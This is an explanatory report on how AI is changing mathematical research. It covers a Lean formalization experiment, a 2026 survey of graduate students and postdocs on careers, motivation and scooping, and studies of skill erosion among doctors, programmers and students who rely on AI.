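Collins and colleagues had already run an experiment between 26 May and 11 August 2025. Eight people completed it, and the researchers excluded one who had not recorded the problems separately. The other seven all had some experience with Lean, in which three called themselves beginners and four advanced or expert. Most had studied mathematics at postgraduate level, but none was an expert mathematician. Each received $240 for an estimated twelve hours of work.

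Participants received six problems with ordinary written proofs and had to translate each statement and proof into Lean. They did three problems in one week with any AI tools they liked, and three in another week with only a text editor and Lean. The order of the two weeks was random.

The easiest problem to state was to find all whole numbers x for which 12x and 9 leave the same remainder when divided by 15. This means that 12x − 9 is a multiple of 15, or equivalently that 4x − 3 is a multiple of 5, which is true exactly when x has the form 5n + 2. One participant proved in Lean that every solution has this form but did not prove the converse, that every number of this form is a solution, and the grader marked the attempt wrong.

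Other problems were easy on paper but awkward in Lean. One was to count the ways to cover a board of two rows and three columns with two dominoes and two single squares. Anyone can draw the possibilities, but in Lean a person must first define a board and a covering. Another was a geometry problem that nobody solved, with or without AI. Its written proof uses a point on a line, chosen to make a given angle. A human reader immediately accepts that such a point exists, but in Lean a person must prove it by showing that the angle varies continuously as the point moves.

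Access to tools raised the chance of a fully correct formalization by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 50. Over the 21 attempts with tools, that amounts to about six extra correct formalizations. The effect on time was unclear. People took an estimated seven minutes longer per problem with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 44 minutes saved to 57 minutes lost.

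The gain in accuracy probably overstates what AI would add to a normal working day. In the week without tools, participants also couldn't use LeanSearch, a search engine that finds theorems in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, from a description in ordinary language. One participant said it was the main thing they missed. One of the six problems was Cauchy's mean value theorem, which had been in Mathlib since 2019, so a search could supply most of the proof. Some of the 30-point gain may therefore come from finding existing proofs, and the experiment can't separate this from help with writing new ones.

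The researchers have analysed only a selection of the more than 80 hours of recordings. Five of the seven participants wrote most of the Lean code themselves. They used AI to complete lines or look up lemmas, and often rejected its suggestions. A beginner in this group stopped to read each suggestion and only occasionally accepted one.

One participant, who had little experience of either Lean or mathematics, let AI do nearly everything. On the remainder problem, they pasted the task into both ChatGPT and Claude, then spent an hour copying code out and error messages back in. Later, they asked GitHub Copilot eight times in five minutes to finish the code and accepted seven of the results unchanged. The final proof was correct, with an apology at the top for how ugly it was. It took about three times as long as the average for that problem, which was the only one of the six the participant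 got right.

The seventh participant used nine tools during the study. On the same remainder problem, they tried a specialized proving model, Copilot's chat, a tool that suggests Lean commands, and Claude. They deleted much of the output and had the proving model write a complete proof, which they began deleting thirty seconds later. They wrote the final version mostly by hand, and it was much simpler because it used a built-in Lean command for whole-number arithmetic.

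### Whether people kept control by choice

Most survey respondents wanted to direct the work and leave the details to AI, but most participants in the experiment directed the work and also did many of the details themselves. The comparison is loose because Collins and colleagues recruited the two groups separately. Still, it raises the question of why the participants didn't leave more of the details to AI.

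They may have enjoyed it, or wanted to understand the result. One wrote that when AI produces too much code, "it makes me lose my mental model of how the program functions". This resembles the worry about deskilling, but the same person was content for AI to fill in an entire proof if it was short and compiled quickly. The tools of summer 2025 were also poor. Another participant found them mostly unable to prove even very simple things, and anyone who doesn't trust a tool with the details has to do them. Participants' wishes for future tools suggest that necessity played a large part. One wanted AI to handle the tedious low-level steps and was happy to supply the main structure, and another asked for automatic formalization and automatic theorem proving.

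If necessity was the main reason, people will have kept less for themselves as the tools improved. Both the survey and the experiment predate the wide use of coding agents, which can run the compiler, read the errors and try again without anyone copying text between windows. Only four survey respondents mentioned using Claude Code, an early agent of this kind. A year later, Alpöge's proof contained more Lean code than a person could read, let alone write. The accuracy figures and the complaints about reliability therefore describe the tools of 2025. The wish to keep strategic control may have lasted longer, since it depends less on the quality of the tools, but nobody has repeated the survey to check.

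The experiment only partly supports augmentation. Participants got more formalizations right with AI, but Collins and colleagues did not set out to measure what happened to the participants' own skill. Some of the seven worked without AI in the week after they had used it, so a larger study with the same design could test for a short-term loss of skill. With only seven people, differences between individuals would hide such a loss.

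The participant who delegated nearly everything comes closest to showing a failure to form skill. They obtained a correct proof that they might not have managed alone, but spent the hour passing messages between programs when they could have been learning Lean. One recording can't show what they remembered afterwards. Bitoun said in his interview that he has found learning Lean helps students in courses such as group theory see how a proof is built, because they have to make every step explicit. Students who have AI write the Lean don't get that practice.

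### Established mathematicians since the summer of 2026

*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) has since reported a survey of graduate students and postdocs. No comparable survey of established mathematicians seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although several people have tried to collect their views.

*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), from the mathematicians' blog Proofs and Prompts, collects short responses gathered after OpenAI's release of 6 October. Roman Sauer was stunned to recognize a trick from his own work in the solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. The hosts left out affiliations and career stages to stress that everyone was in the same position, so the collection can't show whether professors reacted differently from students.

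*Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026) asked for longer answers and some information about each person's position in the profession and the economy. Mark Hagen, a mathematician at the University of Bristol, offered versions with six and fourteen questions, published the replies verbatim and said that this was not a rigorous survey. A commenter wanted statistics instead, with opinions broken down by career stage and employment status. Hagen replied that, as far as he knew, other people were planning such a survey with social scientists.

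In November an anonymous poll opened to anyone who had published an article in a mathematics journal in the past five years. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, participants prove their eligibility through ORCID, a register of researchers, and then rate statements about AI from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The publication requirement excludes the general public, but also new PhDs whose first paper has not yet been published. Participants can skip any statement and add their own, so quite different groups may vote on each statement.

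The evidence about what mathematicians do is firmer. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), Hendrik De Bie, a professor at Ghent University, examined all 152 papers that appeared on the main preprint server in classical analysis and representation theory between 14 and 18 September. In 53 of them, or 35%, the authors declared that they had used AI for the mathematics itself. In eight, they declared only other uses, such as language editing, and in six they stated that they had used no AI. The other 85 papers had no statement.

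De Bie thinks the real share is probably higher than 35%. If every paper without a statement on AI use had used AI for its mathematics, the share would be 91%. He wrote to every paper's authors and had received 33 replies when he published the figures. In one reply, an author said AI had found a link between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers. He did not separate the roughly 300 authors by career stage, so the figures combine students and professors.

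## A survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs in 2026

De Bie's count of AI statements combined students with professors, who have much less to lose. A professor with a permanent post can take a year to find out what AI is good for, but a graduate student has to publish and apply for jobs in the meantime. In the autumn of 2026, three graduate students at MIT, Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff, asked graduate students and postdocs how AI was affecting their work and plans. Their paper, *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, reports the answers of 268 people.

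According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the survey began as a small questionnaire for fellow students at MIT, to gather opinions for a letter to the department about AI. People shared the wider version, an online form open from 17 September to 8 October, through department mailing lists and by word of mouth. Respondents came from almost 60 institutions in at least five countries, mostly the United States. About 85% were graduate students, and all were anonymous. They could skip questions, so the percentages below don't always refer to the full 268.

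The survey opened nine days after OpenAI's models settled the Navier-Stokes problem. It included a question about the declaration on AI that a group of Fields medallists published that month. Nearly all respondents answered before OpenAI's mass release on 6 October.

### Plans to leave academic mathematics

Over the past couple of months, 69.9% of respondents said, they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. About 9% had become more likely to stay, according to *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero 2026), which transcribes several of the paper's charts. Romero takes these results as a sign of a dying field, though he grants that respondents were describing a change in their odds of staying and may act differently.

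The 69.9% includes both people who had gone from near certainty to slight doubt and people who had almost given up. Another question separates these groups better. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI. Only 8%, or about twenty people, had decided to do so, and 56% were undecided.

The sample was not random, and students who worry about AI had more reason to respond than those who don't. Suppose that half of all early-career mathematicians had become less likely to stay, and that they were 2.3 times as likely to respond as everyone else. The survey would then have shown 70%, almost exactly its actual result. The true share could therefore be well below 70%, but for it to be as low as 30%, the discouraged would have to have been more than five times as likely to respond.

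The career question also didn't mention AI, and young scientists have had other reasons to lose hope. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 biomedical PhD students and postdocs shortly after the US government changed its science funding in early 2025. Barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from how they had felt six months earlier. The drop followed frozen and cancelled grants. Young American mathematicians face some of the same trouble, since the government's 2026 budget proposal would have cut the National Science Foundation by 55%.

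Funding cuts are probably not the main explanation, because they began in early 2025 and Brandenberger and colleagues asked about changes since mid-July 2026. In those weeks AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture and settled a series of other famous problems. But these results may have more easily affected students whom the cuts had already discouraged.

Of those who answered a question about tenure-track jobs, 76.3% expected AI to make such jobs harder to get, and 6.9% expected it to make them easier to get. DeepTech reports that one respondent imagined a university manager choosing between paying a postdoc $40,000 a year and buying a professor $2,000 worth of AI. Nearly 70% of respondents also worried that money for mathematics would go to private AI laboratories.

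Another respondent, who would soon be applying for jobs, pointed out that senior mathematicians had proved their expertise before AI could do so much, and asked how a hiring committee would recognize a good young mathematician if AI could replicate their papers. This is the failed proxy that Tao described. A few respondents saw an advantage in the change. One was relieved that new results would count for less, because that would end the pressure to publish as much as possible, and another hoped that committees would start to hire people who explain things well. Judging by the 6.9%, few respondents expected such changes to help them find a job.

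### Using AI without liking it

Most respondents who use AI do so for fairly modest tasks. According to Radar Digital's figures, 85% of those who listed their uses search the literature with it, 68% use it to look for errors and 54% use it to prove specific results. Only 13% had used it to generate complete proofs. One respondent was pleased that AI could quickly find a key technical lemma in textbooks thousands of pages long. Another called it at least as helpful to their research as their adviser.

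Other respondents got very little from AI. One gave an LLM a small lemma of a kind they had heard it would handle well. It correctly replied that the lemma was true and added that the result was well known, but it couldn't produce a reference and its proof was faulty. The respondent considered this a complete waste of time and money. Another found that checking AI's answers took longer and was less fun than working things out with books, professors and online forums.

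About 55% of those who gave an opinion disliked using AI for research, and about 31% liked it. Yet of the AI subscribers who reported how they paid, 62% used their own money. About 17% of respondents used ChatGPT Pro, which costs $200 a month.

These figures are compatible, since people can find a tool useful without enjoying it. Several respondents said that they used AI, or soon would, because other people did. One would strongly prefer never to use it in mathematics, but had felt pressure to do so for some months because colleagues were speeding up their research. This person would follow any field-wide agreement on AI and might use less than it allowed. Another had just finished a project mostly without AI and expected to ask LLMs for more ideas and proofs on the next one, because "it feels like I have to in order to keep up".

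Competition for jobs can lead students to use AI even when they would prefer to work without it. If two such students apply for the same job and only one uses AI, that student will probably have more papers. Each therefore has a reason to use it, whatever the other does. Once both use it, neither has an advantage, and both are working in a way they dislike. If enough students are in this position, a survey will find both widespread use of AI and widespread dislike of it.

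One PhD student who doesn't use AI believes that handing over their thinking at this stage would harm their ability to solve problems, but sees students who use AI publishing more. The student also suspects that people understate their use of AI in the statements they attach to papers.

Mathematicians who avoid AI won't necessarily be seen as working independently either. The respondent whose lemma went badly worried that people now assume everyone uses AI unless shown otherwise, and that this hurts young mathematicians who haven't yet established a reputation. Another respondent, who does use AI, was waiting to be able to use it openly with collaborators instead of "shamefully" on their own.

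Some of the pressure comes from professors. One student's adviser expected heavy use of AI, which left less room for learning things slowly. Another respondent had noticed professors referring students to AI who had asked for a person's help. Different professors had several times asked a third respondent to check AI-generated proofs. The respondent knew that no insult was intended but felt insulted, because the requests turned a collaborator into a "machine checker".

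More than half of the respondents rated their department's response to AI inadequate. One wrote that many people in their department were privately angry, but that the department had not committed to anything and didn't know what to do.

### Scooping and secrecy

A mathematician who mentioned an unfinished idea in a talk used to have some protection, because a listener would need weeks or months to turn it into a proof and the mathematician, who had a head start, would usually finish first. If an LLM can produce the proof in a day, that head start protects the mathematician much less, and a listener can get the proof without skill in the area or much interest in it.

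One respondent described a visitor who learned about a problem the respondent's research group was still working on and later presented the group with an AI-generated proof. The visitor may have meant to help, but the group had shared the problem as something to think about, and now had to decide what to do with a proof that none of them had found.

AI companies can scoop researchers without hearing about their work. One respondent, who doesn't use AI, said AI results had "killed" collaborators' papers. One result was OpenAI's proof of the existence of non-sofic groups, which are systems of symmetries that finite permutations cannot approximate. The other was in percolation theory, which studies when a randomly broken grid still contains an infinite connected piece. The respondent no longer knew what to work on, apart from their own unpublished questions, and feared that someone would give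 even those to an AI.

The first of these announcements also upset people who had no paper at stake. Tasmin Chu, a graduate student who had known about the problem since being an undergraduate, heard the news in a text message from a postdoc. In *Mathematicians need to act*, Chu describes feeling shocked, then angry, and urges mathematicians not to collaborate with AI companies for the foreseeable future.

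Another respondent had stopped pursuing at least two projects because it felt risky to spend two months on a published conjecture that an AI might solve in one attempt. A third project had stalled because someone had published a closely related paper that was fully AI-generated. The respondent needed to understand its results to avoid repeating them, but couldn't work out what the main theorem meant, and none of the paper's human authors could explain it clearly. The respondent had lost several weeks to this. Before AI, a student in that position could normally write to an author and get an answer.

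Some respondents have become more secretive. One no longer wants to post even preprints on social media, and expects to share less of their ongoing work. Another loves talking about current research but now avoids it. One respondent says it is no longer safe to end a paper with a list of open problems and future directions, as many papers do. Another says the same about publishing a partial result, because someone may quickly publish the full solution and make the partial one unpublishable.

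Some respondents are reacting to things that haven't happened to them yet. The person who now keeps preprints off social media says that AI has not affected their research so far. Another, who would find it devastating to lose a long-term problem to AI, says that this hasn't really happened in their field. The survey therefore can't show how common scooping by AI is, but it does show that the fear of it has already changed what some people share and which problems they choose. Those changes do harm even where nobody gets scooped, because a student who hides their problem won't find out that a colleague has already solved part of it.

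### Motivation and proof digestion

About 77% of respondents felt less motivated to do mathematical research, and about 10% felt more motivated, according to Romero. If AI solved a problem they had worked on, 76.5% would be unhappy. Eighty-six people chose "very unhappy" and six chose "very happy".

One respondent spent two weeks on a technical proof of a lemma, found that the proof was wrong, and then watched AI immediately produce a much shorter one. They decided to stop writing such proofs themselves and concentrate on concepts, but weren't sure whether this was good or bad. DeepTech recounts that Woodruff told Scientific American about a young colleague who felt useless.

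Some established mathematicians have suggested that as AI takes over more of the proving, people could move into proof digestion, the work of trying to understand proofs. More than half of the respondents would not want that as a career. This is a little surprising, because when respondents said what they liked about mathematics, understanding an area deeply and creating or appreciating beauty both came ahead of solving problems.

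Respondents give two explanations in their written answers. The first is that they don't think they can get the same understanding from a finished proof as from working one out. One respondent compares an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. They can see that every plank is solid, but they have never touched the rock of the valley below and don't know why the bridge had to be there, which they would have learned from the dead ends. The respondent adds that nobody can derive every known proof alone, but until now it was usually possible to find someone who had walked the route and could pass on what they learned.

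The second explanation is money. One respondent couldn't imagine anyone funding proof digestion on a large scale, and thought the idea came mostly from tenured people wondering what to do with themselves. The respondents were also judging a career made up only of digestion, which many mathematicians who write surveys and give lecture courses might turn down.

Some respondents did not mind AI doing mathematics. One had enjoyed proving new things but cared more about learning the answers, and was happy to learn them from AI. Another saw a contradiction in calling mathematics beautiful and then giving it up because AI does it better. A third thought that many colleagues were grieving and would feel more positive over time.

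A few weeks before the survey, Understanding AI's reporter was surprised to find many of the mathematicians at the July congress optimistic, in a group ranging from prominent professors to incoming graduate students. People who travel to a congress and agree to talk to a reporter may be more cheerful than people who answer a form about AI in their department, which could explain why the mood was worse in the survey. Several major AI results also came out between the congress and the survey, and these could explain the difference instead.

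Losing motivation does not in itself make a student less skilled. But a student who practises less because practice seems pointless will learn less over the following years, and if a student leaves mathematics, the field loses their training.

### Less struggle, and what it does to learning

Several respondents thought AI was already affecting their abilities. One used to work through difficult arguments in papers but now sometimes asks AI for a step-by-step explanation. "I genuinely feel this is making me stupider," they wrote. They find that each time they skip the struggle, the next attempt is harder, and they think this outweighs the benefits of using AI.

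Another respondent says that AI has mostly helped. They get stuck less often and find unsolved problems less daunting, since they can always begin by asking it for ideas. But they have missed a few obvious observations that were not among its suggestions, and they find it hard to look for a sixth idea when AI has already given them five.

The five suggestions can cause a problem even if they are all sensible. Suppose the useful observation is that a certain sum is symmetric, and the suggestions are five standard inequalities. A student with a blank page might write out the sum and notice the symmetry, whereas a student with the list will probably try the inequalities first and may spend a week on them. The second student is using the ability to notice symmetries less, but hasn't necessarily lost it.

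Other respondents describe similar habits as an improvement. One understands papers much faster because most questions no longer have to wait for a meeting with the adviser. Another spends less time on details and more on how the pieces of an argument fit together and how to state the problem. A third respondent says that a lemma that might once have taken days now takes an hour, and that rewriting a paper to cover a more general case is far quicker, which leaves time to think about how to organize the ideas.

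One respondent does more of the work themselves. They ask an AI system to carry out their own idea for solving a problem. Usually it finds a counterexample, or reduces the problem to a lemma that is almost harder than what they wanted to prove. They then rethink the approach and try again. Sometimes this leads to real progress, and sometimes they discover that they knew nothing about the nature of the problem. The AI does much of the testing, but the respondent still has to come up with the ideas and understand why they failed.

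The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that AI reduces the time people spend stuck on details, but they disagree about whether being stuck was useful. The answer may depend on what a person can already do. Someone who has proved three technical lemmas may learn much more from the next one than someone who has proved a hundred. Most of the anonymous writers don't say how far along they are, so readers can't check whether the worried ones are beginners.

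These answers are also self-assessments. The respondent who finds reading harder might have lost some ability, become less patient with slow progress now that a fast explanation is always available, or moved on to more difficult papers. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to test the respondent on reading an unfamiliar argument without AI and compare the result with an earlier attempt at something equally hard. Reports of higher productivity are similarly ambiguous. One respondent describes gains in both the speed and the strength of their results, which doesn't show what they could do without AI.

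Respondents also wrote about the expertise of the whole field. One thought the most important danger was a long-term fall in people's deep understanding of mathematics. Another would be extremely excited about AI in an ideal world, but expects it to reduce what mathematicians collectively understand, even if it could answer any mathematical question. In that scenario, institutions would value human understanding less, funding would shrink and fewer people would study the subject. Collective understanding could fall without any mathematician becoming worse at anything, as when mathematicians left foliations. The survey's answers about careers are the most directly relevant to this concern, though they record what people were considering in September, not how many left.

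A few respondents hesitated to tick any worry about mathematics because they were more afraid that AI would kill everyone. One felt it would be strange to worry about whether mathematics will be rewarding in ten years when there might be nobody left to do it. The counts for concerns about mathematics could therefore be slightly too low.

### After the form closed

The respondents answered before most of that autumn's events. OpenAI's release came on 6 October, more than three weeks before the paper appeared at the end of the month. At a panel at MIT on 16 November, Bryna Kra of Northwestern University said that mathematics had changed more in two months than in the previous hundred years, as Jennifer Chu reports in *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (2026). The survey form had opened at about the start of those two months. Alpöge announced the proof of the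 Riemann hypothesis four days after the panel.

No one has repeated the questions since, so it isn't clear whether the percentages have risen or people have become used to the situation. In a letter published in Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), an anonymous PhD student explained their decision to leave after finishing their doctorate. The student had fully intended to become an academic until recently, and OpenAI's October release strengthened their resolve to leave. In *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”* (2026), Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a professor at the University of Connecticut, urged tenured colleagues to read the letter, saying that many students think the same way.

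The student says they are leaving because they believe the profession is turning into something they "did not sign up for". They say the decision has nothing to do with job security, or with AI being better at mathematics than they could ever be.

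## Whether reliance on AI erodes mathematical skill

Some respondents to the MIT survey believed that AI was making them worse at mathematics, but nobody had tested them. There is a general argument for expecting such losses, and recent studies of doctors, programmers and students are relevant to parts of it.

### The erosion argument

Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, two theorists of machine learning, like working with AI. In the summer of 2025 they used AI agents to write a 50-page paper in three weeks, a job that would normally have taken months. They already knew the outline of their proofs, and the AI filled in the details. It also proved a simple lemma they hadn't known about, which simplified one of their main arguments. But Kearns and Roth's *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (2026), an essay that Amazon Science published in March, also asks how students will acquire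 the skill to work this way. Their worry can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Mathematicians develop intuition through failed attempts.
2. AI removes the need to make those attempts.
3. Judging what an AI produces requires that intuition.
4. People who rely on AI therefore use up the skill that they need to use it well.

Students can learn from failed attempts at a problem such as Erdős's unit distance problem. The simple upper bound on the number of unit distances among n points, about n to the power 3/2, uses only the fact that two points have at most two common neighbours. A student might spend a week trying to improve the bound using only that fact, but every attempt will fail because some abstract networks satisfy the same condition and still have about n to the 3/2 links. After enough failures, the student may realize that a better bound has to use more of the geometry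 of the plane. A student who instead reads a proof of a better bound supplied by an LLM may never find out why the simpler method had to fail.

Students can't easily learn from the literature how mathematicians discover proofs. Gowers, quoted in The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, says that AI models learn from "tidied up proofs that hide the thought processes of their discoverers". A student who reads only finished proofs has the same problem. Psychologists call obstacles that slow people down but help them learn "desirable difficulties". In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to doctoral training and argue that researchers absorb the unwritten knowledge of their field by struggling with bad drafts and faulty code.

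The premise that AI removes these attempts is true for a student who asks for a proof and copies it, but less so for the survey respondent who had AI test their own ideas. That respondent probably saw more ideas fail each week than they would have alone.

Kearns and Roth estimate that AI's proofs were correct perhaps three-quarters of the time. If a paper rests on four such proofs and the errors are independent, all four will be right only about 32% of the time. An expert can find the faulty one and have the AI repair it, but someone who can't find it will often get stuck. The estimate dates from early 2026, and models have improved since. Lean can also catch logical errors without human intuition, but it can't determine whether a lemma is worth proving. Kearns and Roth say only that the skill of judging AI's output is required "for now at least".

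Their argument is about students, and it predicts that students will fail to develop skill. It would predict that experts lose skill only if intuition also fades when people stop making failed attempts. That is plausible, but a mathematician with thirty years of failed attempts may not forget the lessons in two years.

### Gowers's thought experiment

In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Gowers is more worried about mathematics as a whole. The post, from July 2026, discusses a statement on AI that he chose not to sign, though he had attended the workshop that produced it. He imagines a world without AI in which a pandemic kills every mathematician and nobody else. The books and papers would survive, but nobody would know what to do with them, and reviving the subject would take decades.

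He then replaces the pandemic in the story with AI, which leaves people unmotivated to spend years becoming experts. After a decade or two, the literature has grown enormously and no community shares an understanding of any part of it. Almost all of mathematics has become like the forgotten areas of today, which exist only in old papers that nobody reads.

Gowers describes a loss of collective expertise, which experiments on individual skill would not detect. The MIT survey found a fall in motivation, which is closer to what he describes, although the survey covers one autumn and his scenario spans decades.

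After the pandemic, a newcomer would have nobody to ask, whereas in the other version of the thought experiment they could ask an AI. Gowers thinks LLMs are often pretty good at explaining proofs already and will presumably get much better. Pixton found their explanations of papers poor, but the thought experiment is about the future. If Gowers is right that LLMs will improve, someone reviving a forgotten area could probably do it much faster than the survivors of the pandemic.

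Gowers argues that something would still be lost, because mathematics would no longer be a collective endeavour if everyone learned from an AI that wrote the ideal textbook for them alone. Collas (2026) puts more weight on understanding, arguing in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that human understanding is the product of mathematical work and that theorems and proofs are only its residue. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study similarly told Quanta Magazine that AI could deprive mathematicians of the direct experience of understanding. On this view, a body of correct theorems that nobody understands is a failure, even if an AI can explain any of them on request.

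Gowers would be sad to lose a way of life that has sustained him for forty years, but he is uneasy about asking the world to do mathematics the slow way, without AI, just because a tiny fraction of people enjoy it. He would prefer to give most of the credit for an AI-solved problem to whoever explains the solution to other mathematicians, but he also asks why an AI couldn't explain it too, and has no firm answer.

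### Doctors who worked without their usual tool

The best-known evidence of skill decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can flag suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* of what happened at four Polish centres after they introduced such a system. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies.

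*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study that counted only procedures done without AI. Doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the AI system was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Nobody assigned patients or periods at random, so the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Even if the fall was real, its cause is uncertain. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* quotes the researchers' view that doctors who are constantly exposed to AI tools can become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without them. The detection rate can't distinguish doctors who have stopped looking as hard, and could quickly resume, from doctors who have forgotten what a flat adenoma looks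 like and would need retraining. Only the forgetting is skill decay in the strict sense.

In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was taken away.

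Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, and that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using it. The results may also differ less than they appear to, because the Norwegian data on experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. And since AI hadn't helped these doctors find more polyps, they may never have relied on it, in which case using it would have done little to erode their skills.

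The less experienced doctors could have lost some skill without the trial detecting it. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and doctors in training may improve over that time anyway. The trial had no comparison group that never used AI, so it can't show whether they would have improved more without AI.

In an older study covering a much longer period, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues looked at accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. Scientific American reports that when the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This looks more like real forgetting, and it happened on the time scale of a career.

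### Programmers and students who learned with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone had 35 minutes to program two features with Trio and knew that a quiz would follow, which they took without AI.

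The AI users scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, according to Engineer's Codex, a software engineering newsletter. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred trials. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial, reports average scores of 50% for the AI users and 67% for the others. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

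The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants without AI made more errors during the task and had to fix them alone, and Anthropic hypothesizes that this improved their debugging. If so, the trial supports the premise that people learn from failed attempts, though it didn't test this explanation separately. Nobody knew Trio beforehand, so the result is a failure to form skill rather than a loss of existing skill. The quiz came immediately after the task, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap would have lasted a month.

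The closest trial in mathematics, published by Bastani and colleagues in *PNAS* in 2025, involved about a thousand Turkish high-school students, some of whom could use GPT-4 while practising. According to the summary in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), those students scored 48% higher than students without AI on the practice problems, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. This is also a failure to form skill, and the students might easily have missed it because their practice had gone so well.

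Another group, which used a version of GPT-4 with guardrails designed to help them learn, largely avoided the harm, according to *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a paper on training primary-school teachers.

GPT-4 was released in 2023, two years before any model reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics, so students would see fewer wrong explanations but would also have less reason to check an answer before copying it. It is therefore unclear whether repeating the trial with a current model would show more harm or less.

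*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger university trial, run at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. It involved 2,379 students and 30 instructors in subjects from mathematics to English. Fifteen instructors, chosen at random, added an AI tutor to their courses (Barshay, *Same researcher, opposite results*, 2026). The tutor ran on GPT-4o and could draw on the course materials.

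Where instructors taught sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. A drop of that size would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Students with access also took part much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

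Few students used the tutor, so this result should not be read as the Turkish one on a larger scale. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever tried it, and about 40% of those had just one session. If the tutor harmed only the students who used it, they must have lost an average of about 1.9 standard deviations to produce an overall average loss of 0.29. A loss that large would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%, which is hard to believe when many of them used the tutor only once.

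Something else must therefore account for most of the difference. With only 15 instructors on each side, a few strict graders could affect the results considerably. Instructors may also have taught differently once they had a tutor to refer students to. Grades can also fall because students hand in less work, even if they know just as much. At most, the trial shows that students failed to develop skill, and it is much weaker evidence of this than the other two trials.

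Other trials have found that AI helps. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students prepare for an exam that paid them for good results. Students with an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those who had only the textbook. Among students with the tutor, those who had to read on their own first did worse than those who could use it throughout. This result counts against the view that students should always struggle first, though reading a textbook alone is a milder kind of struggle than failing to prove something.

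A much larger study, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (November 2026), covers 7,200 students in 55 science, technology, engineering and mathematics classes. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes and could change them in response to student feedback. At Maryland, by contrast, most instructors left the tutor in its default mode, which gave answers directly.

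### How people use AI

The programming trial suggests why the results vary so much. Anthropic's researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they worked. Twelve relied heavily on the assistant to write or repair their code. Of these, the four who handed over everything from the start averaged 39% on the quiz, and the four who kept asking the AI to fix their errors averaged 24%. The other twelve used AI in ways that helped them understand the code, and the average scores for these approaches ranged from 65% to 86%.

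Seven people in this better group asked the AI only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They ran into many errors, fixed them without help and scored 65%, about as well as people without AI. They were also faster than everyone except those who had delegated everything. A mathematics student might do the equivalent by asking an LLM what the two-neighbour condition means for a network and then trying to find the bound alone.

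Participants chose these ways of working themselves, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. Stronger programmers are probably more likely to ask good conceptual questions and would score higher anyway. The highest average, 86%, comes from only two people. But Castellacci and colleagues describe a similar pattern in two experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, in which students learned to program. On average, access to an LLM made no difference. Students who had it generate solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked for explanations understood more.

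The guardrails in the Turkish trial are firmer evidence because the researchers chose which version of the tool each group got. But they couldn't control how students thought while using it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* calls it plausible, but not directly established, that such guardrails work by getting students to do more of the thinking.

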